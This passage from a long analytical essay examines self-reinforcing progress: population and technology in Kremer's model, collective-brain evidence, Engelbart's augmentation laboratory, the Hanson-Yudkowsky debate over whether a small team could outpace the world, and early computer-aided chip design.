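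Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticized this account in 2016, disputing both the model's assumptions and its reading of the archaeology. The most damaging point, which Fay, De Kleine and colleagues report in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), is that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but still made more complex things such as canoes, clothes and stone tools. Henrich's model implies that the hardest skills should be lost first. The islanders also went on making bone tools for thousands of years after the sea rose, and they may have stopped because they no longer needed them. Tasmania is a single case, so it can't settle whether the model is right.

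In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the pattern across ten Pacific island societies by counting the kinds of tool each used to get food from the sea around the time of first contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Contact with other islands seemed to help too. Manus, with about 13,000 people but little contact with its neighbours, had 28 kinds. Yap had fewer than 5,000 people but much more contact, and it had 43. This fits the collective brain view, in which what matters is how many people one can learn from. But the effect is weak for such a well-known result, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but less than six times as many kinds of tool.

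An earlier and larger comparison, by the archaeologist Mark Collard and colleagues, had found no link between population and toolkits. Kline and Boyd replied that Collard's team had ignored contact between groups. The team then compared 40 small farming and herding societies in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, even after allowing for how risky the local food supply was. *Tool use as adaptation* (2013) describes a different result for hunter-gatherers. In the team's study of North American groups between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, the danger of food running out was the best predictor of elaborate tools. So population seems to matter in some ways of life and much less in others. Even among farmers, better tools may have caused the larger populations,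 by feeding more people.

### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the size of a group, which removes the doubt about cause and effect. Maxime Derex and colleagues did this in 2013 with a computer game. Players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 watched a demonstration of how to draw an arrowhead, which was easy, and a fishing net, which was hard. On each turn they made one or the other for points. Between turns they could see the others' scores and look at one other player's work. The larger groups more often kept both skills, lost less of their skill at making the net, and more often improved on what they had learned.

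Muthukrishna and colleagues ran a similar test with chains of people, in which each person learned from those before them. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans* (2022) reports that skill built up much more in chains where each newcomer could learn from five people than in chains where each had only one teacher. Muthukrishna and Henrich add that when the chains began with experts, skill fell faster and further among those with fewer teachers, which parallels the Tasmanian case.

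Fay and colleagues suspected that something other than group size explained the results of both experiments, because people in them could see the scores, pick the best performer and ignore the rest. They therefore asked 543 students to build paper planes. Some worked alone and built eight planes each. The others worked in chains of eight generations and had to look at every plane the previous generation had made, which meant one, two or four planes. Average flights got 1.38 metres longer for students working alone and 1.21 metres longer in chains where students saw one plane, but hardly changed where they saw two (up 0.22 metres) or four (down 0.23 metres).

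As the theory predicts, the larger groups' first planes varied more, and the best of them flew further. But the larger groups copied less accurately, and Fay and colleagues think that four planes were too much to hold in mind at once. Lack of time does not explain it, since students who saw four planes had as much time for each as those who saw one. A comparison with the lone students is less fair, since they had eight tries and everyone else had one.

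A large group therefore produces more good ideas, but its members gain only if something helps them find the good ones. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, add that groups make more complex things than any isolated person can in the same time, and do best when they are large and only partly connected. If everybody copies the same leader, the group loses its variety of ideas. Outside the laboratory, institutions do much of the work of sorting good ideas from bad. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, write that legal, political and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas have since extended this social view of intelligence to AI.

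### Kremer's loop

Henrich's model lacks a way for better skills to produce more people, and Kremer's supplies one. Let A be the level of technology and N the number of people. Suppose that land accounts for a third of the value of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate for a farming economy. Then the output of N people is A × N^(2/3), and income per person is

A / N^(1/3)

Adding people to the same land makes each of them poorer. Kremer assumes, like Malthus, that population grows when income is above some basic level and shrinks when income is below it. If technology improves, people are briefly better off and have more surviving children, so the population grows until income falls back to where it was. For income to stay the same, population (N) has to rise as the cube of technology (A), so a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people.

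The other half of the loop is about ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. It costs no more to invent the plough for ten million farmers than for ten, so an idea helps everyone who hears of it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate. Since population grows three times as fast as technology, its growth rate is also proportional to its size:

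growth rate of N = k × N

The number of people added each year is proportional to N², so the growth rate rises with the population, N, instead of staying fixed as it does with compound interest. This is Ord's equation with r equal to 2, and in it the population reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kremer fitted the rule to 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. The annual population growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each extra billion people. If we round this to 0.5, a population of 100 million should take 1,000 years to double, and each later doubling should take half as long as the one before. The actual times below come from Kremer's population figures, except the last, which uses a later estimate.

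| World population | Doubling time by the rule | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 million | 1,000 years | 1,100 years (to AD 600) |
| 200 to 400 million | 500 years | 870 years (to about 1470) |
| 400 to 800 million | 250 years | 300 years (to about 1774) |
| 800 million to 1.6 billion | 125 years | 125 years (to about 1898) |
| 1.6 to 3.2 billion | 62 years | 65 years (to about 1963) |
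| 3.2 to 6.4 billion | 31 years | 40 years (to about 2004) |

Kremer took the rate from this same record, so the predicted times were bound to be about right on average. The evidence for the rule is that each doubling took less time than the one before. The prediction in the second line is furthest off, partly because of the Black Death and the Mongol conquests.

### How far to trust the fit

The early figures are very poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and thinks a one-off change of pace fits the evidence at least as well. He also thinks Kremer's model overstates how much new ideas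 contributed to growth before modern times.

In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are close to useless, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 would eliminate the apparent speed-up after that date. But he argued that steady acceleration needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate growth rates with jumps between them, and that it describes the years since 1500, where the data are good, much better. If the ancient figures are uninformative, they also can't be evidence against Kremer. The two men mostly disagreed about which account was more plausible before looking at the data, and better archaeology is more likely to settle that than fitting another curve.

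Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a more careful model to world output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks such as plagues. The growth rate rose less than proportionally with the size of the economy, as its 0.55th power. Projected forward, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman does not believe this projection. He points out that income per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7% or so a year since 1820, and that economists have no simple explanation for such steadiness. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it has seemed over the past two calm centuries, and could speed up or collapse. He also describes Robin Hanson's alternative model, in which history is a few exponential eras, each growing far faster than the last. Output would double in days in Hanson's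 next era, so explosive growth is possible even without a smooth curve.

Kremer's best evidence for the years before 1500 comes from regions that the sea separated when the ice sheets melted, so it does not depend on ancient population curves. The Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island each had to rely on their own inventions. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have pulled furthest ahead, and by 1500 the order of technology matched the order of land area exactly. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania's density was the same as Australia's or slightly higher, but its land was much better. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by luck at 1 in 24.

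That is suggestive, though the regions differed in more than size. The Old World also had wheat, horses and cattle. When Kremer set his simplest model to match the Old World, it gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of his own figure for 1500. That figure was already at the low end of scholars' estimates.

### Was the loop above 1?

Kremer's simplest version leaves out rising research difficulty. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, a 1% improvement makes the next 1% step about 1% harder. The same improvement also brings 3% more people, who produce 3% more ideas, so Burtsev's reproduction number is 3 divided by 1, or 3. The growth rate still rises, in proportion to the two-thirds power of population.

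If Kremer is roughly right, people, tools and institutions together were an amplifying system for thousands of years, by a comfortable margin. Growth was still too slow for anyone to notice, because there were few people to have ideas and each cycle had to wait for children to be born and grow up. World population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1. The model covers technology as a whole, so it does not isolate the contribution of writing. But it does show that a loop can be well above 1 without anyone becoming more intelligent, because this one worked by increasing the number of people.

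The feedback loop between population and technology ended because people became rich. Families can only grow so fast, so once technology was improving quickly enough, births could not keep up and income per person kept rising. At low incomes, people with more money have more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer, partly because their time is worth more and education costs more. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and had halved by 2020. In 1960, the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the earlier growth trend and predicted, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

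With this change, the link from better technology to more people fell from three to zero or below, and the reproduction number of Kremer's loop fell with it. Progress continued because population was still growing and rich countries put a larger share of it into research. In Kremer's more general equations, his estimates imply that technology improves at about twice the growth rate of the population, so population growth of 1% a year sustains about 2% growth in technology, and a constant population eventually sustains none. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson argues that growth has not sped up since 1880 because higher output stopped producing more people, and that it could accelerate again if that link returned. Some economists now give AI workers the role of those additional people.

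### Shared collections and the burden of knowledge

If progress no longer increases the population, institutions have to get more out of each researcher. Most evidence on whether they do is hard to interpret, because good institutions attract good researchers. Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern avoided this problem in their 2011 paper *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, a study of shared collections of biological materials.

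Biologists often work with living cells descended from one original sample. A second laboratory that wants to build on a result needs the same cells and a way to be sure they are the same. In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees, who ran a cell bank in California, showed that many laboratories that thought they were studying various tissues were in fact growing HeLa cells, a fast-spreading line from one woman's cervical cancer. Collections such as the American Type Culture Collection check a sample's identity, store it and send copies to anyone who pays a modest fee.

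Researchers tend to deposit their most important materials, so papers linked to a collection would be cited more even if depositing had no effect. Furman and Stern therefore used several private stocks that moved into the national collection for reasons unrelated to their scientific value, such as a scientist changing jobs. They compared citations to the original papers before and after the move with citations to similar papers whose materials did not move. The move raised citations by between a half and more than double, depending on the comparison. The discoveries were already years old, so the gain came from making them easier to use.

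Citations are an imperfect measure of progress, and laboratories may cite a paper more often just because they ordered its cells. Still, this is unusually clean evidence that an institution can make later research more productive. In Burtsev's formula, such an institution raises χ, the share of a gain that survives to help the next one. But this looks like a one-time gain, because biologists do not use the research a collection supports to build a collection that works twice as well.

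Accumulated knowledge can also slow further growth, because each generation of researchers has to learn what earlier ones found before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, specializing more narrowly, or pooling their knowledge in teams. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones found all three among American inventors. The age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade, inventors became less likely to move between fields, and the number of inventors on each patent grew by about 17% a decade. Jones, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi also found that the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000.

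A rise in team size could have other causes, such as expensive equipment or looser customs about who counts as an author. The evidence on age is harder to explain in other ways. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors began producing major work about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at the start, and did not make up for it by being more productive later in life. For a researcher who stops at 65, starting at 31 instead of 23 shortens the productive career by nearly a fifth, from 42 years to 34.

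The burden therefore means that progress makes later progress harder, which fits the falling research productivity that economists find in fields such as chip making. Institutions have offset part of this burden. Textbooks compress what a student has to learn, and universities and journals help specialists find one another. But teams also have to keep each new member informed, and in the paper-plane experiment people did worse when they had more of their colleagues' work to absorb.

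### Are firms already superintelligent?

At the end of 2012 Sebastian Benthall, a researcher interested in collective intelligence, extended the debate about runaway AI to organisations in a LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*. He counted an organisation's computers as part of it along with its people. Such an organisation, he argued, pursues goals, is far better than any individual at reaching them and spends money on improving itself. It can hire analysts, buy computing power and pay for AI research. He concluded that if a self-improving superhuman intelligence is dangerous when its aims are bad, that danger already exists.

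Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a group worried about AI, told Benthall that organisations did not qualify. He argued that no company is better than people at everything from composing music to proving theorems, and that a company's thinking happens in human brains, whose size is limited by the skull. Benthall answered that an oil company does not need to compose music, and that much of a modern company's thinking happens in data centres.

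The argument that organisations show an intelligence explosion to be unlikely comes from the replies, not the post itself. One commenter remarked that no "corporate singularity" had happened and inferred that it must be extremely hard to bring about. Others thought organisations were a poor guide to AI, because a program could rewrite its own code while a company cannot alter the minds of its staff. Benthall replied with the example of programmers who use a bug-tracking system to manage their work on that same system. Another commenter mentioned Eclipse, a programming tool whose makers use it to write Eclipse itself.

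Neither example shows how strong the loop is. One critic asserted that the feedback ratio for companies is far below 1, and another commenter replied that the whole economy grows exponentially, by a few percent a year. Neither had measured anything, and the economy's growth also came partly from an increase in the number of workers and researchers.

Some replies gave reasons for the ceiling. One commenter estimated that people exchange at most about 60 bits a second by speaking or reading, while the optic nerve carries about ten million. A company's departments are therefore connected far more poorly than the regions of a brain. Skills are also slow to copy. A firm that needs two people who understand a program has to train both, which takes about twice as long. Another commenter cited the physicist Geoffrey West, who found that profit per employee falls as companies grow. By contrast, West,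 Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that a city with twice the population produces about 2.4 times as many patents.

Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, including West and Bettencourt, found in *The mortality of companies* (2015) that about half of the companies on American stock markets disappear within roughly ten years, whatever their age. If firms kept getting better at improving themselves, older ones would be less likely to disappear, and apparently they are not. But when a company closes or is sold, its staff and methods usually move to other companies, so the economy could be above 1 in Burtsev's terms even if no single firm is.

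The remaining objection is that a company cannot alter its members' minds. A commenter pointed out that a company can replace its members with machines, one task at a time. A firm that automated enough tasks would be evidence about automation, and no longer about what people and institutions achieve by themselves.

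## Douglas Engelbart's laboratory

Engelbart planned to leave people in charge of the work and improve everything they use to think. In 1951, as a young engineer, he committed himself to helping people deal with problems he thought were becoming too complex and urgent for them. By 1962 he had a doctorate from Berkeley, a post at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, California, and a detailed proposal for a small group that would build computer tools for its own use, then use each tool to build the next. He got funding and ran the resulting laboratory until the late 1970s.

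### Amplifying intelligence

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had published *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* in 1956. He reasoned that solving a problem largely means selecting a good answer from many possible ones, so a machine that multiplied a person's power of selection would multiply intelligence, as an engine multiplies the power of muscles. A person who can recognise a good answer could set the standard and have the machine search far more candidates than anyone could examine. Much of this is automation in the sense used here, because the machine does the searching.

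The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described something closer to augmentation in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. In 1962 he took charge of computing research at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and became one of Engelbart's first backers.

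In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "intelligence amplification", meaning better networks and better links between people and computers, might be an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI. He wrote that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

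In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) wrote that he had at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification" because he hoped only to match existing intelligence better to the problems at hand. He later accepted it on the condition that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system of person and tools, and that the person was no more intelligent than before.

### The parts of the system

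Engelbart called this combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language covers the concepts people use to divide up the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts. Methodology is how people organise their work, and training makes them skilled enough to use the other three effectively. Someone with all our natural abilities but none of this background could not drive through traffic or request a library book.

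Engelbart insisted on treating the parts together because a change in one makes changes in the others worthwhile. His example was an imaginary typewriter that retypes a line of an old draft when the writer passes a pen-like reader over it. At first this only saves retyping, but a writer who can rearrange a draft in minutes can begin by putting down thoughts in any order. The writer can also keep more elaborate files, because updating them takes little work, and those files make more complicated projects manageable. Engelbart thought it would take a long time to exhaust the consequences of even this one machine.

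He also compared a person solving a problem to a network of contractors, each of whom plans a job, hires subcontractors and checks their work. In a person, one mind with limited capacity has to do all the planning, supervising and record keeping as well as the work itself. A computer that only made the supervising easier would still leave more capacity for the problem. Processes such as writing something down and finding it again occur at every level of a large task, so he expected improving them to have a "highly compounded" effect. This compounding happens within a single task, though, and is not by itself a reason to expect the next improvement to be easier.

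### Four stages and a brick

Engelbart based his case for computers on a history of thinking in four stages. In the first, people handle concepts without words. For example, someone letting a door swing shut pictures the person behind him carrying coffee and sticky pastries, and puts out an arm to stop the door. In the second, people use symbols in their heads, so a shepherd with 27 sheep can remember a number instead of what every sheep looks like. In the third, they move the symbols outside the head, with a stick and sand or pencil and paper. The computer would begin a fourth stage, in which a machine stores, moves and transforms the symbols and displays the results immediately.

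Engelbart suggested that the means people have for handling symbols outside their heads shape both their language and their ability to think. To test this he would have liked to give people a better tool and watch what changed, but he found it simpler to give them a worse one. His group fastened a pencil to a brick and wrote out the sentence "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization." *Augmenting Human Intellect* gives these times:

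| Tool | Time |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary pencil, joined-up handwriting | 20 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick | 65 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large handwriting | 42 seconds |

Writing with a pencil tied to a brick took about three times as long as ordinary handwriting, while typing took about a third as long. Writing larger was the only way to go faster with the brick, and making a second copy tired the arm. Engelbart inferred that if people had never had a handier writing tool, governments and merchants would have kept different records, fewer people would have tried out complicated ideas on paper, and our symbols would need fewer strokes. He claimed only that the exercise gave his hypothesis a little intuitive support.

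The experiment can show little more than this, because Engelbart timed people copying one sentence, which measures handwriting and leaves out thinking. If a researcher takes an hour to write a page of argument and spends five minutes of it moving the pencil, then at the speeds in the table a typewriter would cut the hour to about 57 minutes and a pencil tied to a brick would stretch it to 71. Engelbart would answer that people would not keep doing the same work, because those with a typewriter write more drafts and those with a brick give up. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

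The Vai evidence from Liberia counts against the strong form of Engelbart's hypothesis, since decades of using a script made no difference to people's general reasoning. But his plan needed only the weaker claim that people do better work while using a better tool. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), the version he published for other engineers, Engelbart left the pencil tied to a brick out of his account of the four stages. He instead described an imaginary pocket device that finds any paragraph of a dictionary in under three seconds, and asked how schools and offices would change if everybody carried one.

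### Tools for toolmakers

According to Engelbart, most people who first considered computers as aids to the intellect imagined only a "one-pass improvement", in which the computer makes some task easier but no further gains follow, like the compiler that speeds itself up once. He expected more because the parts of the system depend on one another in a circle. Better handling of symbols should lead to better concepts, and better concepts should let people devise ways of handling symbols that had been too complicated for them before.

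To make use of the circle, Engelbart chose to augment computer programmers first, partly because a programmer can work on a realistic problem alone, with material already in a form that a computer can read. A programmer's success is also easier to judge than a diplomat's or an executive's, because a program either works or does not. Another reason was that the laboratory would do a great deal of programming, so every tool that helped programmers would help its own staff.

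Engelbart's researchers would be developing ways to help people with complex intellectual problems, which was itself a complex intellectual problem. They would therefore be making "better tools for a class to which they themselves belong". Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative feature" of the plan. He proposed to assign four to six energetic people to get better at whatever programming their research required. They would build quick, rough improvements first and use them to build the harder ones. Later a second group would take the tools that worked and adapt them for outsiders, starting with a general kit called CAUG-I. The kit would include tools for making further tools, so that its users could extend it themselves.

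In Burtsev's terms, this arrangement is well suited to raising χ, the share of a gain that remains to help produce the next one, and to shortening the cycle. The people who invented a command could use it the same afternoon, with no customers to persuade. But it has much less influence on *a*, the amount by which a better tool helps its user invent a still better one. Engelbart expected *a* to be large. He thought a concerted effort might increase people's intellectual effectiveness as much as travel had improved "since horseback and sailboat days", which by 1962 meant a factor of fifty or more.

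Engelbart had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records, but he dropped the idea because he did not want to slow the feedback loop down. He wrote that if the group was making progress, nobody would need sophisticated measurements to see it, because its members would plainly be faster at writing programs or finding faults in other people's. He would turn to more scientific methods if no gains were obvious after about a year. This approach is reasonable for detecting a very strong loop but poor for detecting a weak one. If each yearly round of tool-building made a group 20% more productive, the group would be about six times as productive after ten years, which would be obvious. If each round added 2%, the total gain after ten years would be 22%, which changes in staff, projects and equipment could easily hide.

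### What the laboratory built

Engelbart used money from ARPA, NASA and the Air Force to gather a group at the Stanford Research Institute that became the Augmentation Research Center. Its main product was the oN-Line System, or NLS. By 1968 the group had a time-sharing computer, one that serves many people at once, to itself. Each member of staff worked at a screen with a typewriter keyboard, a mouse and a small five-key keyboard, on which one hand could type any letter by pressing several keys together. The disc held 96 million characters, about as many as two hundred novels. Everyone had private files and access to the group's shared ones.

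Following the plan, the group's programmers used NLS to write parts of NLS itself. They could jump from a reference in one part of a program to the part it referred to. They also designed programming languages for describing what NLS should do when a user pressed a key or pointed at a word, along with a compiler-compiler, a program that produces a translator for a new language from a description of its grammar. Improvements to the editor helped them write the languages, which made the editor easier to change. Very few groups at the time could use their own tools to improve those tools so directly.

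On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed the system to about a thousand computer professionals at a conference in San Francisco, in a demonstration later nicknamed "the Mother of All Demos". For ninety minutes he edited text on a large screen, collapsed lists into outlines, followed links between documents and worked on a shared file with colleagues in Menlo Park, whose faces appeared by video. The audience had never seen a mouse, and many of them still handed in punched cards and waited hours for the results.

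Much of what he showed reached the public slowly. According to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, many of his ideas were not common in personal computers and on the Web until almost thirty years after the demonstration. By Burtsev's rule for cycle times, an amplifying gain with a reproduction number of 2 and a cycle of thirty years grows by at most about 2.3% a year. The loop was therefore very slow outside the laboratory, although it was very quick inside it.

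The world mainly adopted the laboratory's equipment and the parts of its software that anyone can learn in a few minutes. It left behind most of the language and methodology, and the long training that Engelbart thought his users needed. The five-key keyboard did not catch on either, nor did the practice of giving every paragraph and even every character a permanent address. Engelbart (1995) was still recommending such addresses to the designers of the Web in *Toward Augmenting the Human Intellect and Boosting our Collective IQ*. He described the software as a secondary product of his framework and the computer as merely a supporting tool. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his work, complains in *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* that research and the market fell far short of the potential he had demonstrated.

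### Decline, and the missing measurement

The laboratory lost most of its funding in the 1970s. Congress had told the Defense Department in 1969 to pay only for research with a direct military purpose, and NASA's budget shrank as the Apollo programme ended. Xerox opened a research centre in nearby Palo Alto in 1970, and several of Engelbart's best people went there, including Bill English, who had built the first mouse. They disagreed with Engelbart, who wanted teams of highly trained people to share large machines. Many of the younger engineers wanted small personal computers that a beginner could use. Some had also tired of his experiments with how the group worked and lived together.

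In the late 1970s the institute sold NLS to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, which marketed it as AUGMENT. By Engelbart's account the system ran for thirteen years at the institute and another twelve as a commercial product. At its peak it used more than twenty mainframe computers across the country. He says it transformed how people worked in many of the organisations that tried it, but he gives no figures for what they gained.

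In the mid-1960s the group timed people selecting text on a screen with a mouse, a light pen, a joystick and other devices, and the mouse did well. But selecting text is a small action within a large task, like the pencil strokes in the brick experiment. To find the reproduction number of the whole laboratory, someone would have to compare how much work successive improvements to NLS took, and allow for the easy ones coming first. In a fictional demonstration in his 1962 report, Engelbart described a program that might have helped. It goes back over the record of a team's work and picks out the steps that contributed most to the result. Neither his 1995 article nor the later debate about his laboratory includes a figure for its speed-up.

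### Why did the team not run ahead of the world?

Robin Hanson brought Engelbart into his debate with Yudkowsky in November 2008, just after asking readers to imagine a company called UberTool. The company finds a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It keeps its main improvements secret and keeps spending its money on making its own toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson accepts that tools sometimes go through "storms" of mutual improvement, but he says that these usually run out quickly and that no more than three in history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

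Hanson thought that Engelbart had come closer to UberTool than anyone else he knew. Engelbart understood very early that computers were unusually good at improving one another, knew in detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet in *Friendly Teams*, his post of 15 November, Hanson observed that the team came nowhere near displacing anybody, and that its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its tools. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped much. Most tools, he argued, need thousands of small insights to become effective, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool was unreasonable to fear, anyone should fear a small team of AI minds.

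This explanation is close to the collective brain view, applied to a few dozen people in Menlo Park rather than to the Tasmanians. Hanson offered it as a judgement, without measurements of the team's productivity.

Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" After reading the opening parts of the 1962 report, he took the idea more seriously but gave two main reasons why it could not have worked.

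The first is hidden mental labour. People notice the visible parts of their thinking, such as words and symbols, and overlook the rest. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing is struggling with the typewriter, Yudkowsky said, cutting and pasting would deliver a 2% improvement instead of the 20% Engelbart expected, because a text editor doesn't help the brain come up with good sentences and arguments. The same would apply to inventing better software. If the hard creative work happens away from the computer, a better editor would give the inventor a one-time gain, like the compiler that speeds itself up.

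The second is dependence on the outside world. A laboratory buys its computers and electricity and gets most of its knowledge from other people, and its own tools don't speed those people up. If it produces only 1% of the progress that it uses, a 50% increase in its productivity speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought a gain that small would be lost among larger effects, since companies and universities routinely hinder their scientists enough to waste more than 10% of their potential.

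All these figures are hypothetical. Yudkowsky chose them to show how a loop that looks strong could be weak, and he admitted to inferring a great deal from a single paper.

### Testing the answer

The claim about hidden labour is Amdahl's rule applied to thinking. By that rule, a tool must remove a sixth of the work to make a writer 20% faster, and about a fiftieth to make him 2% faster. Yudkowsky was therefore supposing that struggling with the typewriter takes up about a fiftieth of a writer's labour. By contrast, if 85% of Licklider's thinking time really was preparation, as his record of his own time indicated, a computer that did all of it instantly would have made him nearly seven times as fast.

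Neither number is reliable, because Licklider studied only himself and may have had some of his ideas while plotting the graphs. Still, his record suggests that the tedious share of intellectual work can be large and varies with the work. Even 85% is well short of what Engelbart's comparison with travel would require. To do a task fifty times as fast, a tool would have to remove 98% of it. Engelbart could reply that he also counted solutions to problems that had been too hard to attempt, which a measure of speed on a fixed task leaves out.

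Engelbart acknowledged the hidden processes. He wrote that people process information unconsciously as well as consciously, that nobody knew how the brain organises what it learns, and that his project could proceed by trial and error without that knowledge. If he made a mistake, it was in judging how much the unconscious processes contribute.

Hanson had already objected to Yudkowsky's earlier estimate that computers might make people 10% more effective. He asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he cared only about improvement that people could reinvest in the next round of tools, and that productivity in office work did not measure this. He pointed out that some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, a text editor that works without a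 mouse, and doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

The distinction is sound, but Emacs is an odd example. It is an interactive, on-screen editor, and its users can write new commands for it while they work. That makes it much like the kit Engelbart wanted to give programmers, which included tools for making further tools. If Emacs was as useful as its admirers thought, it counts in favour of his plan, whether or not its users used a mouse. Controlled trials with programmers could have shown how useful such tools are, but they came much later.

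The argument from outside dependence is stronger but narrower. It explains why one laboratory could not pull away from everyone else, but it does not show that the loop was weak for the world as a whole. If the laboratory gives its tools away, the people who produce the other 99% of the progress can use them too. Yudkowsky recognised this when he said that such a team could only choose between giving its own people a 10% boost and selling the product to give lots of people a 10% boost. Engelbart chose to share his inventions. He showed them to a thousand strangers and lost staff to Xerox, so he never tried the secretive strategy Hanson had described.

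The 1% also depends on what one counts. The laboratory made none of its own chips, but it wrote its own editor and designed several of the languages it programmed in. If it produced a fifth of the progress that mattered to it, the same 50% increase would have added 10% to that progress, enough to notice after a few rounds. Hidden labour would then have to explain most of why the team did not race ahead, and Yudkowsky had no measurement of it.

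The laboratory's history is weak evidence for either man's view, because a self-reinforcing loop takes time and this one ran for only about a decade before the staff and the money left. The history probably rules out the strongest version of Engelbart's hopes, since a team that had become six times as productive at writing software would have found it easier to keep its backers. But it is consistent both with a loop that added 2% a year and with one that added nothing.

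One reader answered the 2008 posts by saying that the world had already built UberTool. The reader argued that nobody could place two billion transistors on a chip without the previous generation of computers, so computing as a whole was the self-improving tool Engelbart had wanted. Yudkowsky thought humanity may well be exploding relative to the rest of the biosphere, but he was asking whether something small could explode relative to humanity. He also doubted that Engelbart would have done any better with his own chip factory and power station, because he did not think using computers to make computers was powerful enough to keep k above 1. That was another guess, but it concerns an industry with decades of figures on both effort and results.

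## Computers used to design computers

In 1971 Federico Faggin and a few colleagues at Intel finished the 4004, the first microprocessor on general sale. They drew the layout of its roughly 2,300 transistors, or electronic switches, by hand at several hundred times its real size and checked it by eye. A person drawing one transistor a second without stopping could have finished the layout in under 40 minutes. At the same rate, it would take about 3,300 years to draw the 104 billion transistors on one of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024.

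The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore. As chips became too complex for draughtsmen to draw by hand, engineers used software to help design them. That software ran on chips that earlier software had helped to design, which makes chip making the clearest older case of computers helping to improve computers.

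### What the software does

Designers first describe what the chip should do in a language much like a programming language. Verification programs then check that the description behaves as intended, but they cannot test every possible input. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years. Engineers instead run a selection of tests and use other programs to prove mathematically that parts of the circuit are correct. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium got some divisions slightly wrong. Five entries were missing from a table inside the chip, a mistake that cost Intel $475 million.

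Logic synthesis turns the description into a network of gates, small circuits that each do one simple operation, such as detecting whether two signals are both on. Many different networks do the same job, and the software looks for one that is fast, small and uses little power. Until the late 1980s, engineers mostly worked out the gates themselves.

Layout software then places the gates and routes the wires between them, which total kilometres on a large chip. Long wires slow signals down, so a bad layout can make a good design run slowly.

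Circuit simulation predicts how the transistors will behave electrically. The best-known program, SPICE, came out of the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s and calculates how voltages and currents change over time. It is too slow to simulate a whole chip, so engineers use it on small pieces and give the results to faster, less accurate programs. These search for the critical path, the slowest chain of gates that a signal must pass through in one clock cycle, because that path limits how fast the clock can run.

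Nobody could do this work on paper for a modern processor. But that is little evidence of how strong the loop is, because an input can be indispensable even if more of it would not help much. Chip designers also need electric light, for example, but brighter bulbs would not help them design the next chip any faster.

### Would old computers have slowed Intel down?

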